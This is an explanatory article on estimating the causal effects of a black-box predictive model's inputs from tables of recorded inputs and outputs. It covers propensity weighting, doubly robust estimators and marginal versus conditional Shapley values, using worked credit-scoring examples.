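# Explaining a black-box predictive model by estimating the causal effects of its inputs from recorded inputs and outputs

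## What does it mean to explain a model by causal effects?

A predictive model is a function f that takes inputs X, such as an applicant's income, age and employment, and returns an output f(X), such as a credit score. In most modern systems, a learning algorithm fits f to past data. The result may be a neural network with so many parameters that a person can learn very little from reading them about why one applicant scored higher than another. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people, who often want to know what caused the output.

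One way to explain a model is to state, for each input, how much the output changes when that input changes and the others stay the same. This is a causal effect, like the effect of a drug on blood pressure that a clinical trial measures. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) proposes estimating these effects from a table of inputs and the model's outputs. It treats the table as data from an observational study, which epidemiologists use when they cannot run an experiment. The input under study corresponds to the drug, and the model's output to the patient's blood pressure.

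### Three kinds of access

A model is a black box to an analyst who does not know its parameters, internal structure, training objective or training algorithm. The term describes what the analyst knows more than it describes the model, since a model can be a black box to a regulator even though the company that built it knows all of these details.

With full access, the analyst has the function and can inspect or compute anything in it. With query access, the analyst can submit any input and see the output, but cannot inspect the function. With records-only access, the analyst has a table of past inputs and outputs and cannot submit new inputs.

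People who evaluate large AI systems use a slightly different scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model on new data. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and even that depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

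Records-only access is weaker still. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) defines it as having a fixed set of n pairs, (x₁, f(x₁)) to (xₙ, f(xₙ)), instead of f itself. Many explanation tools fail in this setting because they need to run the model on inputs they generate. LIME, a widely used one, runs the model on many points close to the case it is explaining.

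Khademi and Honavar describe an analyst who can probe the model with any input, but their estimates use only the table of recorded inputs and outputs. These are the two weaker kinds of access, and they are worth distinguishing because an analyst who can probe the model has other options.

### Why the question is causal

Khademi and Honavar give an example of a question that an explanation has to answer, "Why did John's loan application get approved when Sarah's was not?" Replying that John has a stable job implies a claim about something that did not happen, namely that Sarah would have done better with a stable job and an otherwise unchanged application.

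Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions about x and y into three levels. At the level of association, one asks what seeing a value of x suggests about y. At the level of intervention, one asks what y would be if somebody set x. At the counterfactual level, one asks what would have happened in a particular case if x had been different. A table of records gives associations directly, but answering questions at the other two levels requires further assumptions or further access.

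Some uses of the word "important" need nothing higher. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, list three things people mean when they call a variable important:

- the fitted function, taken at face value, depends strongly on it;
- it contributes a lot to predictive accuracy;
- the response would change a lot if somebody changed this variable and held the others fixed.

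An engineer deciding which columns to stop collecting probably wants the second. Sarah wants the third. (For Zhao and Hastie the response is a real outcome, such as a house price. When the response is the model's own output, the first and third meanings come to much the same thing.)

Association is a poor substitute for the third meaning because inputs are correlated with each other. People with stable jobs are more likely to own homes, so if a stable job raises the score, home ownership will correlate with high scores even if the model's formula doesn't use it. A ranking of inputs by correlation will then put home ownership near the top. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the algorithm tracks a variable that the analyst has left out. An input that merely correlates with that variable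 can then be labeled "important". That label is no guide to action, because Sarah could take out a mortgage on the basis of it and find her score unchanged.

When we explain a predictive model, we know which way causation runs, because f computes the output from the inputs. Data alone do not settle this. In Zhao and Hastie's example, a teacher can predict from a student's grade how many hours the student studied, but adding points to the grade will not add hours of study. The remaining difficulty is that the model's inputs are related to one another.

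Moraffah and colleagues hold that traditional explanation methods consider only correlations, and so cannot estimate how altering a feature would change a prediction. This seems too strong as a general claim, because an analyst who can query the model can alter the feature and observe the new prediction. But it fairly describes the problem for an analyst who has only recorded inputs and outputs.

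### Potential outcomes, confounding and adjustment

We use the vocabulary of the potential-outcomes theory of causal inference, which statisticians associate with Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. We call one chosen input the treatment, T, and the other recorded inputs the covariates, with values vᵢ in case i. The potential outcome Yᵢ(t) is the output that case i would get if the treatment were t. For a predictive model, this is f(t, vᵢ).

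If an applicant owns a home, her recorded score is Yᵢ(1), and the table does not contain Yᵢ(0), the score she would have received as a non-owner. In medicine, such a missing outcome can never be observed, because a patient either has the surgery or does not. An analyst who can query the model can get both scores by submitting the same applicant twice, once as an owner and once as a non-owner, but an analyst with only the records sees one outcome per applicant, as a physician does.

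The average causal effect is the mean difference between potential outcomes at two values of the treatment. For input j and the values t and t′, over n records:

average causal effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(t, vᵢ) − f(t′, vᵢ) ]

For each record, the effect of changing input j from t′ to t is the model's output with j set to t minus its output with j set to t′, with every other input left as it was. These differences are then averaged over all the records, whatever value of j each one actually had. For a yes-or-no input, t and t′ are 1 and 0. For an input such as income, the analyst has to pick two values, and moving from 20,000 to 30,000 may have quite a different effect from moving from 80,000 to 90,000.

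An analyst who has f, or can query it, can calculate this quantity, but one who has only records sees at most one of the two terms for each case and has to estimate the other from different cases. The naive estimate is the mean output of the records with the property minus the mean output of the records without it. This estimate is biased when there is a confounder, a variable that affects the output and also causes the treatment or shares a cause with it. The two groups then differ in the confounder as well as in the treatment, so the naive estimate mixes the effects of both.

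Adjustment is the remedy. The analyst compares only records that have the same values of the covariates, and then averages these comparisons, weighting each by the share of all records that have those covariate values:

adjusted estimate = Σᵥ share(v) × [ mean output given t and v − mean output given t′ and v ]

Khademi and Honavar also estimate the average causal effect, but they weight the records instead of sorting them into groups. With either method, the result equals the average causal effect only if the covariates include every confounder and both treatment values occur at each combination of covariates.

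### A credit model with two inputs

Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 10 + 20A, where A is 1 if the applicant has a stable job and 0 otherwise. The lender also records home ownership, B, and passes it to the model, but B does not affect the score. The analyst knows none of this and has only the records of 100 applicants.

| Stable job (A) | Home owner (B) | Applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
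| yes | yes | 40 | 30 |
| yes | no | 10 | 30 |
| no | yes | 10 | 10 |
| no | no | 40 | 10 |

The naive estimate of the effect of home ownership is the difference in mean score between the 50 owners and the 50 non-owners. Forty owners scored 30 and ten scored 10, so their mean is (40 × 30 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 26. Among the non-owners, ten scored 30 and forty scored 10, so their mean is 14. The difference is 26 − 14 = 12, so owning a home appears to raise the score substantially.

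Owners score higher on average only because more of them have stable jobs. A stable job adds 20 points to the score, and 80% of owners have one, compared with 20% of non-owners. The difference in average score is therefore 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

To adjust for A, we compare owners with non-owners separately among applicants with and without a stable job. Among those with a stable job, owners and non-owners both average 30. Among those without, both average 10. The difference is 0 in each group, and each group contains half the applicants, so the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is the true effect of home ownership on the model's score. The formula for the average causal effect gives the same answer, because the mean score would be 20 whether all 100 applicants owned homes or none did.

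For the stable job, the naive and adjusted estimates are both 20, because home ownership does not distort the comparison. An analyst using naive estimates would therefore report effects of 20 and 12. These add up to 32 points, but the best and worst scores in the table are only 20 points apart.

The reason jobs and homes go together does not matter much. Perhaps older applicants are more likely to have both. Age is then a common cause of A and B, and A is a confounder for the effect of B. The analyst does not need to have recorded age, because age can affect the score only through A, and comparing applicants with the same A blocks that path. But the comparison depends on a minority of the records, the 20 applicants who have only a job or only a home. Without them, no two applicants with the same A would differ in B.

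### Who wants such an explanation, and what they have

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The court held that giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result, which is a statement about potential outcomes.

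The customer has only her own record. According to the full judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, a Vienna court had asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's answer included a list of the scores produced under the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. If the list also included the inputs, it would be the kind of table needed for adjustment, but it would contain other people's data. If a company objects for that reason, or claims trade secrets, the Court of Justice requires it to give the material to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see, so the authority may be the one that holds the table.

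An average effect would only partly answer her question. Suppose a different model scores the same 100 applicants, and owning a home adds 10 points for people without a stable job but subtracts 10 for people with one. Each group has 50 applicants, so the average causal effect of home ownership is again 0, even though it changes every applicant's score. To answer her question fully, we need to make the comparison among people like her.

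Auditors usually have more than one record, but what they have varies. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes several real cases. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances in 2021, it had only counts of right and wrong decisions for each gender. Without predictor values, it could not have adjusted for anything. Two researchers studying the US immigration enforcement agency's risk tool obtained individual records through court orders. In France, the non-profit La Quadrature du Net had neither the outputs of a family-benefits model nor a way to query it, so it built a replica. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors of public-sector algorithms most often see only a sample of inputs and outputs, and very rarely the model's internals.

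A bank might also prepare a table of inputs and outputs for an auditor. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes that the audited company release a synthetic data set that mimics its model's behaviour, which would protect customers' privacy and let the auditor work without querying the model. The auditor would estimate effects from synthetic records, so the accuracy of the estimates would be limited by how closely those records mimic the model's behaviour.

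Even a model's owner can have limited access to it. Ahn and colleagues note that in a production system, each evaluation may be expensive, the engineering around the model may be complicated, and security rules may block explanation software from accessing it. It is then often easier to collect inputs and outputs in advance and work from those.

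## How is each input's effect estimated from a table of inputs and outputs?

Khademi and Honavar built on an earlier method that uses a neural network's internal structure. In *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues treated the network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that compute each variable from its direct causes. A neural network already has such equations, since each unit's value is a function of the units in the layer before it. Substituting one layer's equations into the next eliminates the hidden units and leaves a single equation, output = f(inputs). The inputs may have common causes outside the network, but the method assumes that no input causes another, so setting one input to a chosen value does not change the distribution of the others.

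The effect of setting input j to a value α is the average output when input j is set to α in every case, minus a baseline. The baseline is the mean of that average over the whole range of input j, with all values weighted equally. Each α has its own effect, so the result is a curve.

The obvious way to find the average output is to set input j to α in every training record, run the network and average the results. That requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rejected it because it means going through the training data again for every α, and because the average is noisy when there are many inputs. They used a second-order Taylor approximation around the vector μ of input means, with μⱼ set to α:

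average output ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σₖ Σₗ Hₖₗ(μ) Cov(xₖ, xₗ)

Hₖₗ is the second derivative of f with respect to inputs k and l. The covariances come from the training data, except that any covariance involving input j is zero because that input is fixed. The first-order terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a further shortcut reduced the time for one such calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. The method then fits a polynomial to the results so an analyst can look up the effect at any α.

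The method computes those derivatives using the network's structure and parameters, which an outside analyst does not have. The definition of the effect does not require this information.

### The conjecture

Khademi and Honavar reason that a structural causal model made from a network is a translation of the network, so it cannot contain information that the network lacks. They conjecture that the network's outputs on a large enough sample of inputs contain the same information. If so, an analyst who could compute an effect from the structural causal model could estimate it just as well from a table of inputs and outputs.

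They do not prove this conjecture. It is true if the table contains every possible input, because such a table specifies f completely. A real table contains only the combinations that happened to occur, so whether the conjecture holds depends on which inputs are in the sample as well as how many.

### The procedure

1. Collect n records, each with an input vector X and the model's output f(X).
2. Choose one input as the treatment T. The other inputs are the covariates V.
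3. Give each record a weight, so that T and V are unrelated in the weighted table.
4. Fit a model of the output to the weighted records, and take from it the estimated effect of T.
5. Test the hypothesis that this effect is zero.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other inputs as the treatment.

The result is the causal attribution, a list (a₁, …, aₘ) with one entry per input. The entry aⱼ is the estimated effect of input j if the test rejects the hypothesis that the effect is zero, and 0 otherwise. Khademi and Honavar reject this hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

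With that threshold, an input that has no effect gets a non-zero entry one time in twenty. If a model has 20 such inputs and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false non-zero entry is 64%. Khademi and Honavar describe no correction for this. An input with a real effect can also get an entry of 0 if the table has too few records to detect the effect.

To explain why two cases got different outputs, the method compares them on the inputs with large attributions. Suppose that, in the credit example, John has a stable job and rents his home, while Sarah owns her home and has no stable job. The attribution is 20 for the job and 0 for home ownership, so the job explains the whole 20-point gap between their scores. The attribution equals the gap only because each input in this model has the same effect for every applicant.

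Statisticians were treating each variable in turn as the treatment well before 2020. The usual way to rank variables was to fit one predictor and derive each variable's importance from the fit. *Statistical Inference for Variable Importance* (van der Laan, 2006) instead proposed defining each variable's importance as a specific quantity and building a separate estimator for it, with a p-value and a confidence interval. Bembom, Petersen and colleagues applied this approach to a list of candidate mutations in HIV. Khademi and Honavar later used a predictive model's output as the outcome, in place of the real-world measurement used in the HIV work.

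### Weighting the credit example by hand

In a simple example of step 3, the treatment, B, is whether an applicant owns a home, and the covariate, A, is whether the applicant has a stable job. Each record's weight is the share of all applicants who have that record's value of B, divided by the share who have it among applicants with the same value of A.

Half of all applicants own a home, but 80% of those with a stable job do. A homeowner with a stable job therefore gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The other 20% of applicants with a stable job each get a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

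| Stable job (A) | Home owner (B) | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 0.625 | 25 | 30 |
| yes | no | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 30 |
| no | yes | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 10 |
| no | no | 40 | 0.625 | 25 | 10 |

In the weighted table, half of the owners and half of the non-owners have a stable job. The weighted mean score of the owners is (25 × 30 + 25 × 10) / 50 = 20, and the non-owners' mean is also 20, so the estimated effect of owning a home is 0, which is correct. Because the table is symmetric, the same weights can be used to estimate the effect of a stable job, which is 30 − 10 = 20.

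Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then depends heavily on a few records. Khademi and Honavar used an earlier version of the software package *WeightIt*, whose manual (Greifer, 2026) gives a measure of this loss called the effective sample size. It is (Σw)² / Σw², roughly the number of unweighted records that would give the same precision. Here it is 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the weighted table of 100 applicants gives about the same precision as 64 unweighted records.

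### Weights for a continuous input

For an input such as income, densities replace the shares. The weight of record i is

wᵢ = p(tᵢ) / p(tᵢ | vᵢ)

The numerator is the marginal density of the treatment, which measures how common the value tᵢ is in the whole table. The denominator is the generalized propensity score, which measures how common tᵢ is among cases with the covariates vᵢ. Multiplying the joint density p(t, v) by this weight gives p(t) p(v), so the treatment and covariates are independent in the weighted table.

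Suppose that income and years in employment, both measured in standard deviations from their means, are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. Among people with employment of +1, income averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Someone in this group with the average income of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.67, someone with an income of −1 gets 3.6, and someone with an income of −2 gets 21. A few unusual people can therefore dominate the estimate, and their weights are likely to have the largest errors if the analyst uses the wrong formula for the denominator.

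### The six estimators

In the credit example, the shares came from counting. With many continuous inputs, hardly any two records have the same covariates, so the analyst needs another way to get the weights. Khademi and Honavar tried six methods.

| Estimator | How it gets the weights |
|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | Predicts the treatment from the covariates by regression and converts the prediction error into a density |
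| Covariate-balancing score | Uses a regression too, but picks coefficients that remove the weighted correlation between treatment and covariates |
| Nonparametric covariate-balancing score | Chooses the weights directly, with no formula for the treatment, so as to remove the same correlations |
| Boosted models | Predicts the treatment with a sum of many small decision trees |
| Optimization-based weights | Solves a quadratic optimization problem for the weights, with a limit on the remaining imbalance |
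| Super learner | Predicts the treatment with a combination of several prediction models |

Inverse probability weights are the simplest. WeightIt estimates them by default with a linear regression and a normal density, according to *Propensity Score Weighting Using Generalized Linear Models*, the manual page for the version that Khademi and Honavar used. The default weights will be wrong if the relationship between income and age is curved, or if income has a long upper tail.

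Fong, Hazlett and Imai (2018), in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score for a Continuous Treatment*, developed both balancing scores because ordinary weights can fail to balance the covariates. They used data on political advertising in 16,265 US zip codes and measured imbalance with an F-statistic for how well the covariates together predicted the number of advertisements. The F-statistic was 29.3 in the raw data. Ordinary inverse weights raised it to 215.3, boosted models lowered it to 2.60, and the two balancing scores lowered it to below 0.5. The estimated effect of 1,000 advertisements on campaign contributions also varied with the method, from 477 with ordinary weights to 4,935 and 6,518 with the balancing scores and 11,162 with boosted models.

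The nonparametric score often has no solution when there are many covariates or when they predict the treatment well. Both conditions are common among a predictive model's inputs, several of which may measure nearly the same thing. Fong and colleagues therefore added a version that allows some leftover correlation but penalizes it. The optimization-based weights also have a tolerance, which Khademi and Honavar set to 0.1.

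With boosted models, the analyst must choose the number of trees. Zhu, Coffman and Ghosh (2014), in *A Boosting Algorithm for Estimating Generalized Propensity Scores with Continuous Treatments*, tried every number up to 20,000 and kept the one that left the smallest average correlation between treatment and covariates after weighting. They compared this method with linear regression on simulated data where the true effect was 0.4. When the treatment depended on thresholds and interactions among the covariates, the average error was 0.037 for linear regression and about 0.010 for boosting. When this relationship was linear, linear regression did slightly better, with an error of 0.017 compared with at least 0.021 for boosting.

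The super learner combines predictions from several candidate methods into a weighted prediction. It sets the weights by cross-validation, which tests predictions on held-out records.

Several of these methods aim only for zero correlation, which is weaker than independence. If income is high for both the youngest and the oldest applicants, it may have no correlation with age and still depend on it. Some newer methods aim for full independence. *Causal Generalization of Continuous Treatment Effects under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses one of them as a comparison and describes its criterion as distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also picks up curved relations.

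### What the single number measures

Step 4 requires a model of the output. Khademi and Honavar do not specify the form of their model, but they report one number per input. If the model is linear in the treatment, that number is the slope.

Few black-box models respond linearly to their inputs, so the slope of a fitted line needs interpretation. *Identification and Estimation of Optimal Continuous Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that any estimate that averages the output times a balancing function α(T, V) of the treatment T and covariates V equals a weighted average of the causal derivative, provided that α averages to zero at every value of V and α times T averages to one. The causal derivative is the slope of the output's response at each value of the treatment. A slope fitted to correctly weighted records meets both conditions. But different choices of α weight parts of the response curve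 differently, so two valid estimators can give different effects for the same model.

An average of slopes can also be zero when the input strongly affects the output. Suppose a score is 100 − T², where T = (u − 50)/10 and u is the percentage of their credit limit that an applicant uses. Applicants are spread evenly on both sides of 50%. The score rises as u approaches 50 and falls beyond it, so the best straight line is flat. The expected estimate is therefore zero, and the causal attribution will usually list 0 for the only input that affects the score.

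An input's effect can be estimated by fitting a curve of the output against that input and comparing the curve's height at two chosen input values. Zhu and colleagues fit the curve with splines, which are polynomials joined end to end, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues use polynomials.

### Does one correct model suffice?

Khademi and Honavar state that the estimate is unbiased if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct, a property called double robustness. This would be valuable here because knowing the correct outcome model would mean already having the black box's formula. With double robustness, the analyst could concentrate instead on how the inputs relate to each other.

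The claim is too broad for weighting followed by a regression. Suppose an analyst in the credit example wrongly assumes that jobs and home ownership are unrelated, and so gives every record the same weight. If the outcome model contains only home ownership, the estimate is the naive 12. If it also contains the job, the regression gives the correct formula, 10 + 20A, and the estimated effect of ownership is 0. A correct outcome model can make up for bad weights, but only if it includes the covariates. Khademi and Honavar write their outcome model as a function of the treatment and all the inputs, which would allow this correction, but it would come from the regression rather than from any of the six weighting methods.

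Zhu and colleagues point out that even with correct weights, a weighted estimate is reliable only if the analyst correctly specifies how the average output varies with the treatment. *Evaluation of the Effect of a Continuous Treatment* (Kreif, Grieve and colleagues, 2015) discusses another common approach, which adds the generalized propensity score to the outcome regression as a variable. That approach needs both the propensity score model and the outcome regression to be correct.

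Fong and colleagues tested the weights without covariates in the outcome model. They simulated 500 data sets of 200 records for each of four situations, with ten covariates and a true effect of 1.

- With a correct treatment model, ordinary inverse weights had little bias, whether or not the outcome was linear in the covariates.
- With a wrong treatment model and a linear outcome, ordinary weights failed badly, while both balancing scores recovered the effect.
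- With a wrong treatment model and a nonlinear outcome, every method failed. With 1,000 records, boosted models were still off by about 0.5 and the parametric balancing score by about twice that.

The balancing scores' success with a linear outcome follows from the algebra. If the output is θT + Σ βₖVₖ, the slope on the weighted records is

θ + Σₖ βₖ × (weighted covariance of T and Vₖ) / (weighted variance of T)

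The balancing scores make all of those covariances zero, so only θ remains, even if the weights are wrong in other ways. Optimization-based weights give the same protection to the extent that they remove the same covariances. Ordinary inverse weights and the super learner do not give it. A flexible treatment model such as the super learner only makes errors less likely, although Khademi and Honavar describe it as robust to errors in either model or both.

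This protection is of limited use for explaining a neural network, because people rarely choose one when they expect a linear formula to work. Several of the six estimators remove only linear relations, so they can agree on a wrong answer if the inputs have curved relations with each other and with the output. This limits Khademi and Honavar's advice to trust an attribution when the estimators largely agree.

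### Estimators built for double robustness

The augmented inverse-probability score combines the two models so that either one can correct the other. For a yes-or-no treatment, let m₁(v) and m₀(v) be the outcome model's predictions with and without the treatment, and let e(v) be the treatment model's probability of treatment. The score of record i is

m₁(vᵢ) − m₀(vᵢ) + Tᵢ (Yᵢ − m₁(vᵢ)) / e(vᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ) (Yᵢ − m₀(vᵢ)) / (1 − e(vᵢ))

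The estimated effect is the mean of these scores. The first two terms are the effect according to the outcome model. The other two are that model's errors on the actual records, weighted by inverse probability. If the outcome model is correct, its errors average to zero and the weights do not matter. If the treatment model is correct, the weighted errors measure the outcome model's bias and cancel it.

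Suppose the outcome model in the credit example ignores jobs and predicts 26 for every owner and 14 for every non-owner, so it estimates the effect of ownership as 12. Suppose also that the treatment model correctly assigns a probability of ownership of 0.8 to applicants with a stable job and 0.2 to the rest.

The 40 owners with a job scored 4 points above the prediction, and the 10 without one scored 16 below it. Their weighted errors add up to 40 × 4 / 0.8 − 10 × 16 / 0.2 = −600, or −6 per applicant over all 100. The same calculation for the non-owners gives +6 per applicant. The estimate is 12 − 6 − 6 = 0.

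| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimated effect of home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| ignores jobs | correct | 0 |
| correct | 0.5 for everyone | 0 |
| ignores jobs | 0.5 for everyone | 12 |

The last row is the same as the naive estimate because neither model accounts for jobs. van der Laan's estimators of variable importance are also doubly robust. For a continuous treatment, the score needs some changes, because few records have exactly the value of interest and the analyst has to use records with nearby values.

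Double machine learning also fits two models, but works with their errors. Morimura, Oka and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Modeling for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, describe a standard version, which assumes that the output is θT + g(V) plus noise. The function g can have any form. The analyst trains one machine-learning model to predict the output from the covariates, and another to predict the treatment from the covariates. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves two residuals per record, r_Y for the output and r_T for the treatment. The estimate is

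θ̂ = Σ r_T r_Y / Σ r_T²

The analyst also splits the records into several parts and computes the residuals in each part with models trained on the other parts. This is called cross-fitting. Without it, a model that had memorized its training records would leave residuals too close to zero to compare.

In this example, a stable job is the treatment and home ownership is the covariate. Owners have a mean score of 26, and 80% of them have a stable job. An owner with a stable job therefore has an output residual of 30 − 26 = 4 and a treatment residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The ratio of the output residual to the treatment residual is 20 in this group and in the other three, so the estimate is 20, the true effect.

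This formula is less robust to a wrong model than the augmented score. The estimate is still 20 if the output model predicts 20 for everyone, but it falls to 12.8 if the treatment model predicts 0.5 for everyone, even when the output model is correct. Small errors change the estimate much less, because they affect it only when squared or multiplied together. This property, called Neyman orthogonality, lets analysts use machine-learning predictions, which are never exactly right. An analyst who wants full double robustness can keep the cross-fitting and use the augmented score in the last step.

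The assumption that θ is the same for everyone is usually false for a black-box model. If the effect varies with the covariates, the formula gives an average that puts more weight on the cases whose treatment is hardest to predict. In a lender's table, the estimated effect of a stable job would then mostly reflect applicants whose other details are poor predictors of whether they have a stable job.

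## Is the estimated effect about the model or about the world?

Suppose an analyst estimates that a stable job adds 20 points to a lender's credit score. This is how much the score changes when only the employment entry on an application changes. By itself, the estimate doesn't show that an applicant who finds a stable job will gain 20 points, or that a stable job makes people more likely to repay.

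### Inputs and attributes

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's real attribute from the number that goes into the model. The two are normally equal, but they have different causes and effects. Sarah's real employment may depend on her education, and it may affect whether she can buy a home. The employment entry affects only the model's output, and anyone with access to the form can change it without changing the other entries.

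Inside the computer, every input is a potential cause of the output and no input causes another. This is true whatever causes what outside. In a patient, a disease causes symptoms, but in a diagnostic model the symptom entries cause the predicted disease. An analyst can therefore define an input's effect without knowing how the real attributes affect each other. If S is a set of inputs and we set them to the values x_S, the average output is

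E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The remaining inputs, X_rest, keep their usual joint distribution. They stay correlated with each other but not with the inputs in S. When S contains one input, this average is the partial dependence, and the average causal effect is the difference between two such averages.

### Shapley values and the unused input

Janzing and colleagues used this distinction to address a dispute about Shapley values, a popular way to explain single predictions. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one case's output and the average output. We reveal the case's inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output changes at each step, and average over all possible orders. For input j out of n, the result is

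φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

The dispute is about how to define v(S). In the conditional version, v(S) is the average output among cases that share this case's values for the inputs in S. In the marginal version, it is the average E[f(x_S, X_rest)] defined above. The paper that introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, defined v(S) conditionally but approximated it with the marginal average, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the better definition.

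Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. For a case where both are 1, the expected outputs are as follows.

| Known inputs | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, if we know that x₂ is 1, we also know that x₁ is 1. Revealing x₂ first therefore raises the expected output by 0.5, while revealing it second doesn't change it. x₂ gets the average, 0.25, and x₁ also gets 0.25, so the two inputs get equal credit even though the model uses only x₁. In the marginal version, revealing x₂ doesn't change the expected output in either order, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 0.5.

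A non-zero conditional Shapley value for an input is therefore not evidence that the model uses that input. The marginal version avoids this error, but it requires the value of f(0, 1). That combination of inputs never occurs in these data, so an analyst with only the records could not calculate the marginal value.

Critics of the marginal version object to its use of implausible input combinations, even when the analyst can query the model. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, a model's output has little practical relevance for implausible inputs that were absent from its training data. A 20-year-old with 30 years of employment would be one such input. This is a good reason to distrust some marginal values, but conditional values still don't measure what the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two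 versions coincide only when the inputs are mutually independent, so the choice between them matters for most real data.

### When the conditional version is useful

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) recommends the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the process that produced the data.

To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

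For a linear model, this result follows almost directly from arithmetic. The marginal Shapley value of input j is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. That is also how much the output falls when the input moves to its average. So the test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but it is weaker evidence of what would help a real applicant, who has to change the attribute itself and not just the value entered into the model.

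For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The genes it keeps may not be the ones that affect the response. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 true causes, because those values spread credit across each correlated group.

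A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want the credit spread among correlated genes. But Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated inputs, spreads the credit even with marginal values. A researcher could therefore get some of this benefit by fitting an elastic net instead.

Conditional values can also expose proxies. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with inputs the model does use. An auditor could check in the same way whether a lender's model tracks ethnicity after the lender has removed it from the inputs, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary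 correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

### Direct and total effects

Sarah cannot honestly change the employment entry without changing her employment, and a new job may change other things about her. For example, suppose the lender's score is now 10 + 20A + 10B, where A is a stable job and B is home ownership, and that getting a stable job raises a person's chance of owning a home from 0.2 to 0.8.

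The direct effect of a stable job is the change in the score when A changes and B stays as it is, which is 20 points. The total effect also includes the change in home ownership that the job brings about:

total effect = 20 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 26

The table of 100 applicants has the same counts as before, with new scores.

| Stable job (A) | Home owner (B) | Applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
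| yes | yes | 40 | 40 |
| yes | no | 10 | 30 |
| no | yes | 10 | 20 |
| no | no | 40 | 10 |

A stable job makes a difference of 40 − 20 = 20 points among owners and 30 − 10 = 20 points among non-owners. Adjusting for every other input therefore gives the direct effect. Khademi and Honavar balance each treatment against all the other inputs, so every entry in their causal attribution is an estimate of a direct effect.

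With no adjustment, the mean score is 38 for applicants with a stable job and 12 for those without, a difference of 26. This naive estimate equals the total effect of having a stable job because we assumed that nothing affects both jobs and home ownership. For home ownership, the naive estimate is 22, since owners average 36 and non-owners 14, but the total effect is only 10 because owning a home does not affect whether someone has a stable job in this example.

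We can't tell from the table whether having a job leads to owning a home, owning a home makes it easier to keep a job, or age leads to both. All three explanations fit the same 100 records, but they imply different total effects.

| | Direct effect | Total effect if jobs lead to homes | Total effect if homes lead to jobs | Total effect if age leads to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 20 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
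| Home ownership | 10 | 10 | 22 | 10 |

The direct effects are the same in every case, so people don't have to agree on how jobs, homes and age affect each other. This is a considerable advantage for an analyst who has only records.

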